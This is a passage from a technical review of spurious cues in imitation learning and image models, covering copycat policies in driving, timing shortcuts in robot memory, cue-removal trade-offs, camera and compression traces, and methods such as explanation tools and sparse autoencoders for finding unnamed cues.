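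The experiments used six simulated robots, and the policies took two successive readings of the joint positions as input. To detect copying, the researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. For all six robots, the learned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the average squared error was 0.0011 for the policy and 0.0086 for the expert. Under some policies, another robot, Half-Cheetah, never started to move.

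The remedy trains a second network, an adversary, to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while training the policy to prevent this. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove too much of what the policy needs to predict the next action, because the two are usually similar. The adversary therefore also receives the next action, so the policy only has to remove information about the previous action that the next action does not already provide.

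In Hopper, as in Pong, the policy that better predicted held-out expert actions earned less reward. The policy with this adversary had about ten times the prediction error of the plain one (0.0095 against 0.0009) but earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293).

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, worked out when training will prefer to copy. Let ε be the fraction of frames at which the expert's action changes in a way that past actions do not predict. Suppose that copying costs an error of 1 at each of those frames and nothing elsewhere, so that its average error is ε. The policy that would perform best in use also has some error on the recordings, E, because demonstrations are noisy and images are hard to learn from. Training favours the copier over that policy whenever

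E > ε.

When the expert drives more steadily, ε is smaller and copying looks better. Adding more driving of the same kind doesn't change this, because ε is a fraction. Wen and colleagues concede that the argument is not fully rigorous, since some third policy might beat the copier on both counts, but it leads directly to their remedy. They train a small network on past actions alone, find the frames where it fails, and give those frames more weight in training. This increases the training loss from copying without anyone having to say what is in the frames.

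They tested the idea in CARLA, a driving simulator, on routes with dense traffic.

| Routes completed | Policy also receives its speed | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Several frames | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Several frames, with extra weight on changes | 43.4% | 36.8% |

When the policy was given its speed, the extra frames made it worse, and reweighting only restored it to single-frame performance. In the second column, where the policy needed the earlier frames to estimate its speed, the reweighted version made much better use of them. But Wen and colleagues found that if the weights were too extreme, training neglected the ordinary frames and the car sometimes could not even keep to its lane.

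People can see the copycat cue, because motion is visible in a video, and they can describe it in ordinary words such as "it just kept braking". They missed it because nobody thought of the driver's own behaviour as part of the scene.

### Why editing the images does not help

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, traced the cue to the past frames. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, and replaced every past frame with a copy of the current one. The current frame was unchanged and showed no obstacle or red light, but an ordinary policy with several frames as input now stopped in 40.88% of cases. The identical frames made the car look stationary, and the policy continued that apparent behavior.

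The relation between frames had changed in that experiment, although no individual frame contained anything false. Editing the contents of a single image cannot address such a change. If an engineer repaints the background in every frame of a demonstration, the robot's arm still moves the same distance from one frame to the next, so the previous action is as easy to recover as before. Repainting each frame differently would add noise but leave the arm's movement in place. Erasing the movement would remove the cue, but also the information about speed that the designer had added the frames to provide.

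Targeted augmentation is also limited because it keeps the recorded action as the label, and in nearly every recorded example the right action resembles the last one. In CARLA's 100-hour dataset, Chuang and colleagues found that the squared difference between consecutive actions was below 0.001 in 68.8% of cases. Repeating the last action therefore remains a good prediction however many augmented copies an engineer makes. Breaking the link between past and next actions requires examples in which similar pasts lead to different actions. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) introduces a driving benchmark built on this principle. It gives a car one second of recorded history and then assigns it various destinations, such as one that requires a left turn where the original driver went straight on.

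Chuang and colleagues propose a remedy that changes the network instead of the data. One branch takes the past frames and is trained to predict only how the action will change, a task for which the previous action is little help. A second branch takes the current frame and the first branch's features and outputs the action. In dense traffic, this raised the number of completed routes from 34 to 52 out of 100, and the share of needless stops in the frozen-history test fell to 16.18%.

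All of these remedies require someone to know beforehand that the previous action is the problem. The adversary uses the previous action as its target, the reweighting uses a network with no other input, and the two-branch design subtracts it.

### Longer memories

Newer policies do not always copy their past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar predictability test to two types of policy on three simulated tasks. Older regression policies, which output a single best estimate of the action, depended on their past actions more than the demonstrators did. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, had the opposite fault, with a dependence roughly 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations.

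Torne and colleagues therefore do the opposite of the adversarial method. They train the policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones, which forces it to retain the information that the earlier method was meant to remove. They report that success rates tripled on average. An engineer who had read only the older work would have made these policies worse by trying to stop them from copying past actions.

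Later results are mixed. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) reports that longer histories did not always improve its policies, even though all of them predicted their past actions. It attributes part of the original gain to another step, which trains the image encoder on short histories and then freezes it. Torne and colleagues had presented that step as a way to save computation without affecting performance. Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found that it substantially harmed their policies. These findings may all be right, since the tasks and network designs differ, but nobody yet knows which part of the method generally protects a policy with a long memory.

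In one simulated task from Mark and colleagues, the policy must enter a fixed seven-digit password on buttons that change places in every episode, so it has to keep track of how many it has pressed. They also tried to help it directly by training the network to output that number explicitly. The outputs became more accurate on new expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

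This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to name the intended feature instead of the spurious ones. The network found some way to read the count from the experts' histories, but that method failed as soon as the policy made mistakes and its histories stopped looking like an expert's. Mark and colleagues attribute the failure to poor coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations sample only the smooth ones. Training the policy to predict longer sequences of future actions reduced the problem but did not remove it.

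Discarding most of the past worked better. A person describes the events that matter, such as a button press. A vision-language model then finds the frames where they occur, and the policy receives only those frames and the recent view. On real robots, this raised success rates by up to 70% over the best alternative. As with the object masks in the previous section, people specify what is relevant and the method discards the rest, so it can remove timing cues that nobody has identified.

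### Waiting that counts as work

The clearest recent example of a timing cue comes from a simulated task in which a robot must pick up a cube and put it down a set number of times, then press a button. The scene looks much the same after each repetition, so the policy keeps a memory of 32 timestamped frames spaced evenly over the episode. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) made the robot stand still twice, for five seconds each time. Success fell from 47 of 50 episodes to 16, and from 44 to 10 on a similar task. In nearly all the failures, the robot pressed the button too early.

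They then repeated the pauses but kept those frames out of the memory. Success returned almost to its original level, so the interruption itself had done little harm. The policy had treated the passing of time as progress. This works well in the demonstrations because people and scripts proceed at a steady pace. Elapsed time alone gives the right count 89% of the time on the first task and 80% on the second. Zhang and An also changed the time stamps while leaving the robot undisturbed. The policy stopped early again when they multiplied the stamps by 1.5, and did extra repetitions when they halved them.

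People can understand elapsed time without an instrument or a new concept. They missed this cue because the benchmark was supposed to measure memory for events, and a policy passed it by using elapsed time instead.

The cue was hard to remove even once it had been named. A policy trained without time stamps still fell to 21 and 14 successes under the pauses, because the paused frames still took up places in its memory. Zhang and An also tried the standard remedy of adding pauses to the training demonstrations. On the first task, pauses then caused no further drop in performance, but only because the policy had become worse at counting without them. On the second, it handled pauses no better than a policy trained without the added pauses. Zhang and An trained each of these versions only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. This kind of augmentation can also supply only pauses in which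 the robot stays still. An engineer cannot create examples of a fidgeting robot by replaying old footage, because the objects in the footage would move too.

Changing what enters the memory worked better. Zhang and An collapsed every stretch that ended with the robot and its surroundings back in an earlier state. Without retraining, this at least doubled success under pauses, fidgets and failed grasps. The detector for these stretches relied on information that only a simulator provides, such as exact contact forces. It also sometimes mistook a genuine repetition for a non-event, because putting the cube back also returns the scene to an earlier state.

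Pauses in demonstrations cause a different problem. Chen and colleagues observed that people controlling a robot tend to hesitate before a difficult movement, such as grasping a glass, and that policies learn to stop at the same places, sometimes permanently. Deleting the pauses from the data needs careful tuning and can reduce precision, because delicate work also requires small, slow movements. Chen and colleagues instead detected when the policy was idling and nudged the arm back towards its starting position. This raised success rates by 5 to 10 percentage points in simulation and by 15 to 35 on a real task of plugging in a connector.

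Deleting the pauses anyway might also make a policy more likely to rely on the clock. Zhang and An attribute the counting failure partly to demonstrations with almost no idle time, where a policy can infer progress from the clock without penalty. Deleting pauses produces this kind of data.

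## What removing one cue does to the others

Removing one cue, such as pauses, can change the influence of other cues that predict the same action, as a small calculation shows.

### An illustration with three signals

In this hypothetical example, a robot must move left or right, each is correct half the time, and three signals help indicate which. The intended feature is the object as the camera sees it, but part of the object is often hidden, so this feature indicates the correct action only 85% of the time. In training, the object's colour indicates the correct action 95% of the time, and a faint pattern from the sensor does so 90% of the time. The three signals err independently.

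The best predictor treats the signals as weighted votes. The weight of each vote is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is how often the signal is correct:

- object: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73
- colour: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94
- sensor pattern: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = 2.20

The two smallest weights add up to 3.93, which is more than the largest weight, so the policy follows the majority of the three signals. This makes it correct in 97.4% of training examples.

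If an engineer who knows about the colour but not the pattern randomises the colour and keeps the recorded actions, colour is correct half the time and its weight drops to ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The other weights stay at 1.73 for the object and 2.20 for the sensor pattern, because recolouring the object doesn't change how often those signals are correct. When the two disagree, the policy follows the one with the larger weight, so its action always matches the sensor pattern and the object has no effect.

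| Conditions | Before the fix | After the fix | Using the object alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 97.4% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour scrambled | 87.5% | 90% | 85% |
| Pattern scrambled | 90% | 50% | 85% |
| Colour and pattern scrambled | 67.5% | 50% | 85% |

The engineer would probably check the fix by scrambling the colour. The scrambled colour is correct half the time by chance, and the old policy is then correct if at least one of the other two signals is (1 − 0.15 × 0.10 = 98.5%). When the colour is wrong, both of the other signals must be correct (0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5%). The old policy therefore averages 87.5%. The new policy scores 90%, the accuracy of the pattern it follows, so the test shows an improvement.

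Suppose the robot then goes to a home with different colours and a new camera, where colour and the camera pattern each indicate the correct action only half the time, independently of each other. When the object indicates the correct action, the old policy is right if at least one of the other two cues agrees, which happens 75% of the time. When the object indicates the wrong action, both other cues must be right to outvote it, which happens 25% of the time. The old policy is therefore correct 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 67.5% of the time. The new policy follows only one of the two uninformative cues, so it is correct 50% of the time, though following the object alone would have given 85%.

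Even if an engineer had thought to test the pattern before the fix, the test would have given little warning of how strongly the policy would depend on it afterwards. Reversing the pattern changed the old policy's decision only when object and colour disagreed, which happened in 18.5% of training examples, whereas after the fix it changes every decision.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) likewise argues that evaluations generally confirm that a model avoids a known cue, not that it uses relevant features, and that removing that cue can lead the model to exploit others that nobody has identified.

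### Losing an accidental ally

The fix left the weight of the sensor pattern at 2.20, but it removed another cue that had often agreed with the object when the pattern was misleading. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves that this happens in a linear model of the same kind as the illustration, and calls it a loss of accidental support.

The proof also shows that randomising one more cue can never lower such a model's accuracy in the worst case, where every remaining cue points the wrong way. In the illustration, if colour and pattern both mislead while the object is correct, the policy fails both before and after the fix. The fix does harm when only the pattern misleads, because the policy used to handle that case. An engineer who looks only at the worst case would miss this harm.

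The engineer does not always have to find every cue, as long as the intended feature outweighs all the remaining cues combined. If the sensor pattern had been correct only 80% of the time, its weight would have been 1.39, and randomising the colour alone would have been enough to make the policy follow the object.

Neural networks do not combine cues this simply, so Alavi also tested them on images. One set consisted of photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of training images, and the watermark matched it in 90%. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. These losses were smaller than the gains in worst-case accuracy, which rose from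 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomised, to 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and to 98.2% with both.

The losses were much larger with more cues. Alavi added eight artificial cues, such as a coloured border and a faint grating, to pictures of cats and dogs, and randomised four of the cues. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on images where the only misleading cues were among the other four.

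Faulty edits make it riskier to remove one cue and leave another. In the bird images with randomised backgrounds, Alavi let 5% of the edits paste in the wrong type of bird while keeping the old label. Worst-case accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Such edits make the bird a less reliable signal, so the watermark more easily overrides it in the model's predictions. This risk applies to methods like DFA, which depend on an image editor.

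### Cars, alleys and cows

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) named the effect after the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up another. It introduced a dataset called UrbanCars, in which each picture has a car in the centre, a scene behind it and another object to the right. The network must classify the car as urban, such as a hatchback, or country, such as a truck. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear at the same rates with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows or horses.

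An ordinary network scored 97.6% on pictures with the same mix of backgrounds and objects as the training set. Li and colleagues measured how many points it lost when the background, the object or both were of the unusual kind. They also tried several established remedies that use labels for the cues. The table shows one that gives extra weight to the groups of pictures the network handles worst.

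| Points lost with | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Labels for background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Labels for object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Labels for both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When only one cue was labelled, all four remedies tested made the network rely less on that cue and more on the other. The loss from the unlabelled cue grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. In all eight runs, however, the network outperformed an ordinary network when both cues were unusual, as the linear theory predicts for the worst case.

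Some methods try to avoid the need for labels by guessing the cue from what a network learns early in training. They ran into the same problem, because the network learned the background first and the object a little later. When one such method, EIIL, based its guess on a network trained for one pass through the data, it cut the loss from unusual backgrounds to 4.2 points but raised the loss from unusual objects to 24.7. With a network trained for two passes, it suppressed the object cue and strengthened the background cue instead, and the losses were 21.5 points for backgrounds and 6.8 for objects.

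Li and colleagues also found a cue that nobody had planted. ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers, had been in use for years, and many of its pictures of cartons have a plainly visible watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to the test pictures cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, from 76.1% to 49.4%. Every other model they tested also lost accuracy.

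The evidence that targeted augmentation amplifies other cues is weaker than the evidence for methods that use cue labels. One augmentation redraws pictures in random artistic styles so that texture no longer helps. It left the watermark in place, or even made it stand out more. Adding a watermark then raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the difference amounts to three pictures. Across all categories, the drop in accuracy from adding a watermark rose only from 25.4 to 25.9 points. On UrbanCars, an augmentation that removed all reliance on the co-occurring object increased the drop from unusual backgrounds only from 15.3 to 16.0 points. Larger shifts came from methods that use known or inferred cue labels, and from CutMix, a general-purpose augmentation that pastes part of one picture into another. CutMix increased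 the drop from unusual backgrounds to 45.0 points.

Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer for each kind of augmentation. Another classifier predicts which kind of change a new picture shows and weights the final layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. Somebody still has to list the kinds of cue in advance, and Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that nobody can remove shortcuts without an assumption of this kind.

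### Where camera traces come from

Ramos and colleagues found that image encoders retain traces of compression and of the camera. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They suspected that the traces predict what is in a picture, since people photograph different things with different equipment and publish the pictures in different ways.

They first looked for such correlations in existing data, using Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. Its value for compression settings and picture categories was 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet, with 1,000 categories, and 0.067 in the larger version, with about 21,000. Both values are low, but for each of four network designs, the version trained on the larger dataset retained more information about the traces, and the traces interfered more with its object recognition.

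The same pattern appeared in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web. About 40 million of them still included their camera settings. Pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds had different exposure times from pictures of kitchens. Stojnić and colleagues assembled three subsets of 6.4 million pictures each, in which the association between topic and camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The encoders they trained on the subset with the strongest association were the most affected by camera traces and the worst at recognising objects.

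These comparisons leave room for other explanations, because the collections differ in more than their traces. The team therefore planted a correlation between compression and category in ImageNet. They combined 11 levels of JPEG quality with two ways of storing colour to get 22 compression settings, and randomly assigned one to each category. They recompressed every training picture, using its category's setting with a chosen probability and a random setting otherwise. When that probability was 0%, compression carried no information about the category. At 100%, it narrowed the category to a small group, because 1,000 categories shared 22 settings.

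The network relied more on compression as the correlation grew stronger. When the correlation was strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on those with the planted compression. Results were similar with two other network designs and when the planted correlation was with resizing instead.

Planting a correlation between compression and the picture categories also made it easier to recover from the network how much a picture had been resized, which company had made the camera and what the lens aperture was. The experimenters had not linked any of these to the categories. A normally trained network picked up information about resizing in its early layers and gradually lost it in the deeper ones, but the network trained with the planted correlation kept it in the deeper layers. That network seems to have learned to use fine pixel detail in general, not just compression marks.

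### Removing one trace weakens others

If the network learns these traces together, it might also lose them together. Stojnić and colleagues used two methods to test this with the correlations that occur naturally in ImageNet.

Blurring pictures during training made a network less sensitive to compression and resizing but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to grey made it much less sensitive to all three. This combination doesn't require knowing which camera took each picture, or even that cameras leave traces.

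The other method repairs an already trained encoder by adding a linear layer, which turns each embedding into a new one of the same size. Training alternates between this layer and a classifier that learns to predict the compression setting from the new embedding. While the classifier is fixed, training adjusts the layer to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible, to push apart pictures that share a compression setting, and to keep each embedding close to the original so that useful information survives. This cycle runs ten times. The labels come from recompressing ImageNet pictures at known settings, so the method requires no records of how the encoder's original training pictures were processed.

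The results below are for ResNet-50. The first three rows show by how many percentage points each trace could shift recognition or matching accuracy, depending on which pictures shared it.

| | Ordinary training | Blur, colour changes and grey | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of compression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Effect of resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Effect of camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
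| Camera manufacturer identified | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Objects recognised | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Although the added layer was trained only against compression, it nearly halved the effect of resizing and cut the effect of camera type by a third. It also reduced sensitivity to traces in a range of released encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP. ResNet-50 lost about a point of object-recognition accuracy with either method, while the released encoders mostly kept their accuracy or improved slightly. Some traces remained even with both methods, and a classifier could identify the manufacturer 18.9% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing.

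The extra augmentations, which weaken the traces, also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture, from 44.2% to 45.0% on corrupted photographs, from 34.5% to 37.7% on artworks and other renditions, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. These gains may have little to do with camera traces, because training on grey and blurred pictures might improve accuracy on sketches anyway. The added layer is better evidence, because its training varied only compression. It improved accuracy in many cases, with the largest gains for the encoders that had been most sensitive to traces, but it sometimes made less sensitive ones such as DINOv2 worse.

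Generated pictures do not easily solve the problem. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on pictures made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, all compressed in the same way. These networks were still about as sensitive to compression and resizing as networks trained on real photographs. The team suggests that the generator reproduces the traces in its training data, along with their links to particular subjects. A simpler explanation is that the networks were trained on only one compression setting, so they did not learn to ignore the others. If the team is right, an engineer who uses a generator to repaint backgrounds may add new traces while removing the visible cue.

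### Why the two results differ

Stojnić and colleagues say that their finding contradicts that of Li and colleagues. The two findings can both be right if removing one cue reduces reliance on the others when they share a low-level signal, but increases it when the cues are separate. This is an inference from the two studies, and neither tested it.

Compression discards fine detail in an image, resizing smooths it or fills it in, and a camera's lens and internal processing also alter it. A network can detect all of these changes through the same few features, so training it to ignore those features weakens every cue that depends on them. An alley and a fire hydrant share no such feature, so making the alley uninformative leaves the hydrant as easy to detect as before and removes a signal that could contradict it.

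Blur reduced sensitivity to compression and resizing but hardly affected camera traces until the team added colour changes, which suggests that the different traces only partly overlap. Similarly, Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that training on altered pictures helped most when the visible damage in the test pictures looked like the alterations. Several popular augmentations did much worse on other kinds of damage. The artificial cues on the cat and dog pictures fit this pattern too. A border and a grating have little in common, and randomising four cues gave no protection against the rest.

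The two studies also differ in ways unrelated to shared signals. The planted cues in UrbanCars were very strong. A two-way cue that is correct 95% of the time scores 0.90 on the scale where compression scored 0.047 in ImageNet. Removing a cue that barely affects the decision can't shift much reliance to anything else. Stojnić and colleagues also didn't measure whether their encoders came to rely more on backgrounds or other visible cues, so their fix may have reduced reliance on some other cues while increasing it on others. One could test this by planting compression and background cues at equal strength in the same pictures, removing the compression cue, and then measuring reliance on resizing and background.

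A third outcome, seen in robot experiments, is that reducing reliance on one cue has little effect on reliance on another. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) trained a real robot arm to put a requested object into a requested container. In trials designed to provoke each failure, the original policy reached for a distracting object near its wrist camera 68% of the time and lifted its gripper after closing it on nothing 82% of the time. Adding distractors to the wrist images in training cut reaching for distractors to 36% but left empty lifts at 80%. Adding relabelled recordings of random and failed movements cut empty lifts to 44% but left reaching for distractors at 64%. Neither fix made the other failure worse, although with 50 trials per test a change of several points could have gone unnoticed.

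Reliance can shift from one cue to another only when both affect the same decision, which may explain why no shift occurred here. The distractor affected which object the arm reached for, while the closed gripper affected whether it lifted. In UrbanCars, the background and object cues both affected the same prediction.

Liu and colleagues also tried removing the wrist camera. The arm then went for the distractor in only 12% of trials, the lowest rate of all, but its task success fell from 42% to 26% because removing the camera took away the view it needed to grasp things along with the distracting one.

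*MiMu* (2025) suggests that a weak cue can sometimes draw a model away from a strong one, but says that such interactions need further study. A single penalty can also target separate cues if they share a property. On a real robot, Gerigk and colleagues used one training penalty to counter a policy's reliance on both cup colour and background, because both revealed which task the robot was supposed to do.

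An engineer who does not know that a cue exists cannot tell whether it shares a signal with the cue being removed. In the glass mug example, randomising the material would probably leave a camera trace intact and increase its influence on the robot. Blurring the images to remove compression marks might unintentionally weaken the trace, but it could also blur the reflections that show the mug is glass.

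## Testing for dependence on a cue nobody has named

The main evidence for approving a policy to leave the laboratory is usually a high success rate. Many VLAs now succeed more than 95% of the time on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) tried the benchmark without training a policy. Their system finds the demonstrations that most resemble the current scene and reuses short stretches of their actions. It succeeded 91.7% of the time.

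A high score in familiar scenes is therefore weak evidence about what a policy relies on. Some better tests need only the trained policy and a few altered scenes, so it makes sense to start with those.

### Crossing every cue on the list

In a crossed test of a named cue, a shortcut rate near 100% shows that the policy depends on the cue, and near-perfect success shows that the cue does not control the policy's choice under those conditions. The result applies only to that cue. Engineers also have to repeat the whole set of tests each time they retrain the policy, because removing one cue can strengthen its reliance on another.

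Software can make the list of cues longer. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for text classifiers that collects ordinary training examples in which a suspected cue is present but the correct label differs from the one the cue suggests. If the classifier predicts the suggested label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent, the method tests the cue further. *SpurLens* (2025) searches for cues in models that handle images and text, using an object detector to find pictures with and without a suspected object. The effects it calculated for 20 pairs of objects and cues closely matched those based on human labels (r = 0.988). But an object detector finds only things that have names, so it could find a fire hydrant but not a compression pattern.

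An engineer can also remove the intended feature and see whether the policy still succeeds, which requires no list of cues. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, gave VLAs an empty instruction. The success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 99.2% to 96% on one group of LIBERO tasks and from 98.8% to 12% on another. A robot that does the right task without an instruction must be inferring the task from the scene. That may be harmless if the scene allows only one sensible task, but success on the first group is then no evidence that the policy follows instructions.

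### What explanation tools find

An engineer who has run out of cues to suggest may turn to software that explains a network's decisions. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such tools would reveal a cue the user did not expect.

The researchers planted a cue in only one category of training images, such as X-rays of children before puberty. The cue was a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, and the images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays or photographs of dogs. To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to images that the network had put in other categories. They classed the network as dependent if more than 85% of these images moved to the cue's category, and as normal if fewer than 10% moved, whichever cue they added.

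The tests covered three kinds of tool. Feature attribution maps how much each pixel contributed to a decision. Concept activation measures how much a decision depends on a concept that the user supplies. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a decision.

They scored the similarity of the maps on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results of four attribution methods for the tag on hand X-rays.

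| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue: dependent network's map of a tagged image, and an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue: dependent and normal networks' maps of untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: normal network's map of a tagged image, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

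High scores are good in the first row and bad in the other two. All four methods highlighted the tag when the network depended on it, but they highlighted it almost as strongly when the network did not. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue. That conclusion is not clear-cut, because three of the four scores are low, which means the two networks' maps did differ. But in practice an engineer has no normal copy of the network for comparison. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

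Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for dependent and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. Training-point ranking brought up more images with the planted cue, including the blur, but only if the user knew to start from an image that contained it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

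| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Dependent model, no warning | Dependent model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw an explanation rated the model that depended on the cue one point lower than people who saw none. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. The only group that clearly rejected the model had both a warning and concept activation, and it did so only when the cue was visible.

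These tools can therefore support an engineer's suspicion about a visible cue if the engineer tests an image containing it. However, a reassuring explanation is not a reason to approve a policy. The experiments used image classifiers, so the tools could perform differently on robot policies, but a moving arm seems unlikely to make a faint cue easier to spot.

A newer technique depends less on the user's guesses. Kang and Anzaku (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, remove small pieces of an image one at a time to measure how much a network relies on areas outside the relevant object. The user has to know which area matters, but not what the cue is. The technique is better suited to detecting a watermark than a compression trace, which would still be present in the other pieces after one was removed.

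### Looking for features inside the policy

Recent work on VLAs tries to recover the categories that the policy itself uses. Its main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the policy's internal numbers, or activations, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

x ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

Here x is the activations at one moment, b is a constant, each u is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature, and each α is a weight. Training makes the sum match x as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. Training uses no labels, so a feature could in principle track a camera trace that nobody knows about.

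Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to π0.5 and OpenVLA in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. They examined 120 randomly chosen features and matched 95 to a recognisable event or visual state. Two of the other 25 were inactive, and the remaining 23 responded to something the researchers could not identify.

Swann and colleagues also classed between 89% and 99.5% of features as memorized, depending on the model and its training data. A memorized feature stays active through much of an episode, but only in a few episodes and typically in one or two scenes, whereas a general feature responds to an event, such as a grasp, across many tasks. They obtained these proportions from a simple classifier fitted to 30 hand-labelled features, and regard them mainly as a way to compare models. They suggest that a monitor could warn users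 when a policy is relying on memorized features. Such a warning would be useful even if nobody could name the cue, but it would not identify the cue, because episodes from one scene tend to share a table, lighting and a camera, and the feature could be responding to any of them.

The researchers test whether a feature affects behaviour by artificially increasing it while the robot runs. Increasing one feature that was normally active just before a grasp made the arm hover over objects instead of picking them up. Many other features were just as easy to interpret, but increasing them had little effect or an unpredictable one. Swann and colleagues point out that a feature may not correspond to a single human concept.

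Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, dispute that most features are memorized. They think the earlier team got that result because it averaged all the activations from a frame before analysing them. Their method, MIND, keeps the activations separate and retains a feature's name only if it also fits new episodes. For 12 of 14 kinds of motion in OpenVLA, holding one named feature at a high value made the arm move in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%.

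MIND also uses the features to detect and explain failures, but it names them using a list of concepts that the researchers fix beforehand, and its failure monitor ignores features without names. It can report that the policy decided to close the gripper too early, but if a camera trace prompted that decision, the report will not mention the trace.

Grant and colleagues point out that each object tends to be in the same place during training, so a feature that tracks the object also tracks its location, and changing the feature cannot show whether the policy uses the object or the location. So they recorded a policy's activations during one task and substituted them while it attempted another task in a different scene. π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. In a similar test on a real arm, they moved a block 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm went to the old position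 in all 50 trials.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements to fixed coordinates. However, for π0.5 they substituted activations in layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer network, by which point the policy may have already settled on a movement. The experiment shows what those layers contain, but it is weaker evidence about which parts of the image led to that movement.

Another of their results matters more for faint cues. They replaced π0.5's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, which had averaged over the parts of the planned action. The reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variation in the activations, but the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The policy depended on the small part that was lost, and a faint cue could be in the part that an autoencoder leaves out.

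These methods improve on the tools of 2022 because they can produce candidate cues that nobody suggested and test how those cues affect behaviour. They do not overturn the blinded study's result. That would take a similar study with robots, in which researchers plant a faint cue in the demonstrations and see whether engineers who don't know about it can find it. The VLA studies were not designed to test this.

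### Identifying where a frame came from

Another approach tests the training data for cues without naming them. An engineer hides the relevant objects in each frame and trains a separate network to identify the session, site or task the frame came from, using only the remaining pixels. If the network succeeds, those pixels contain information about the source.

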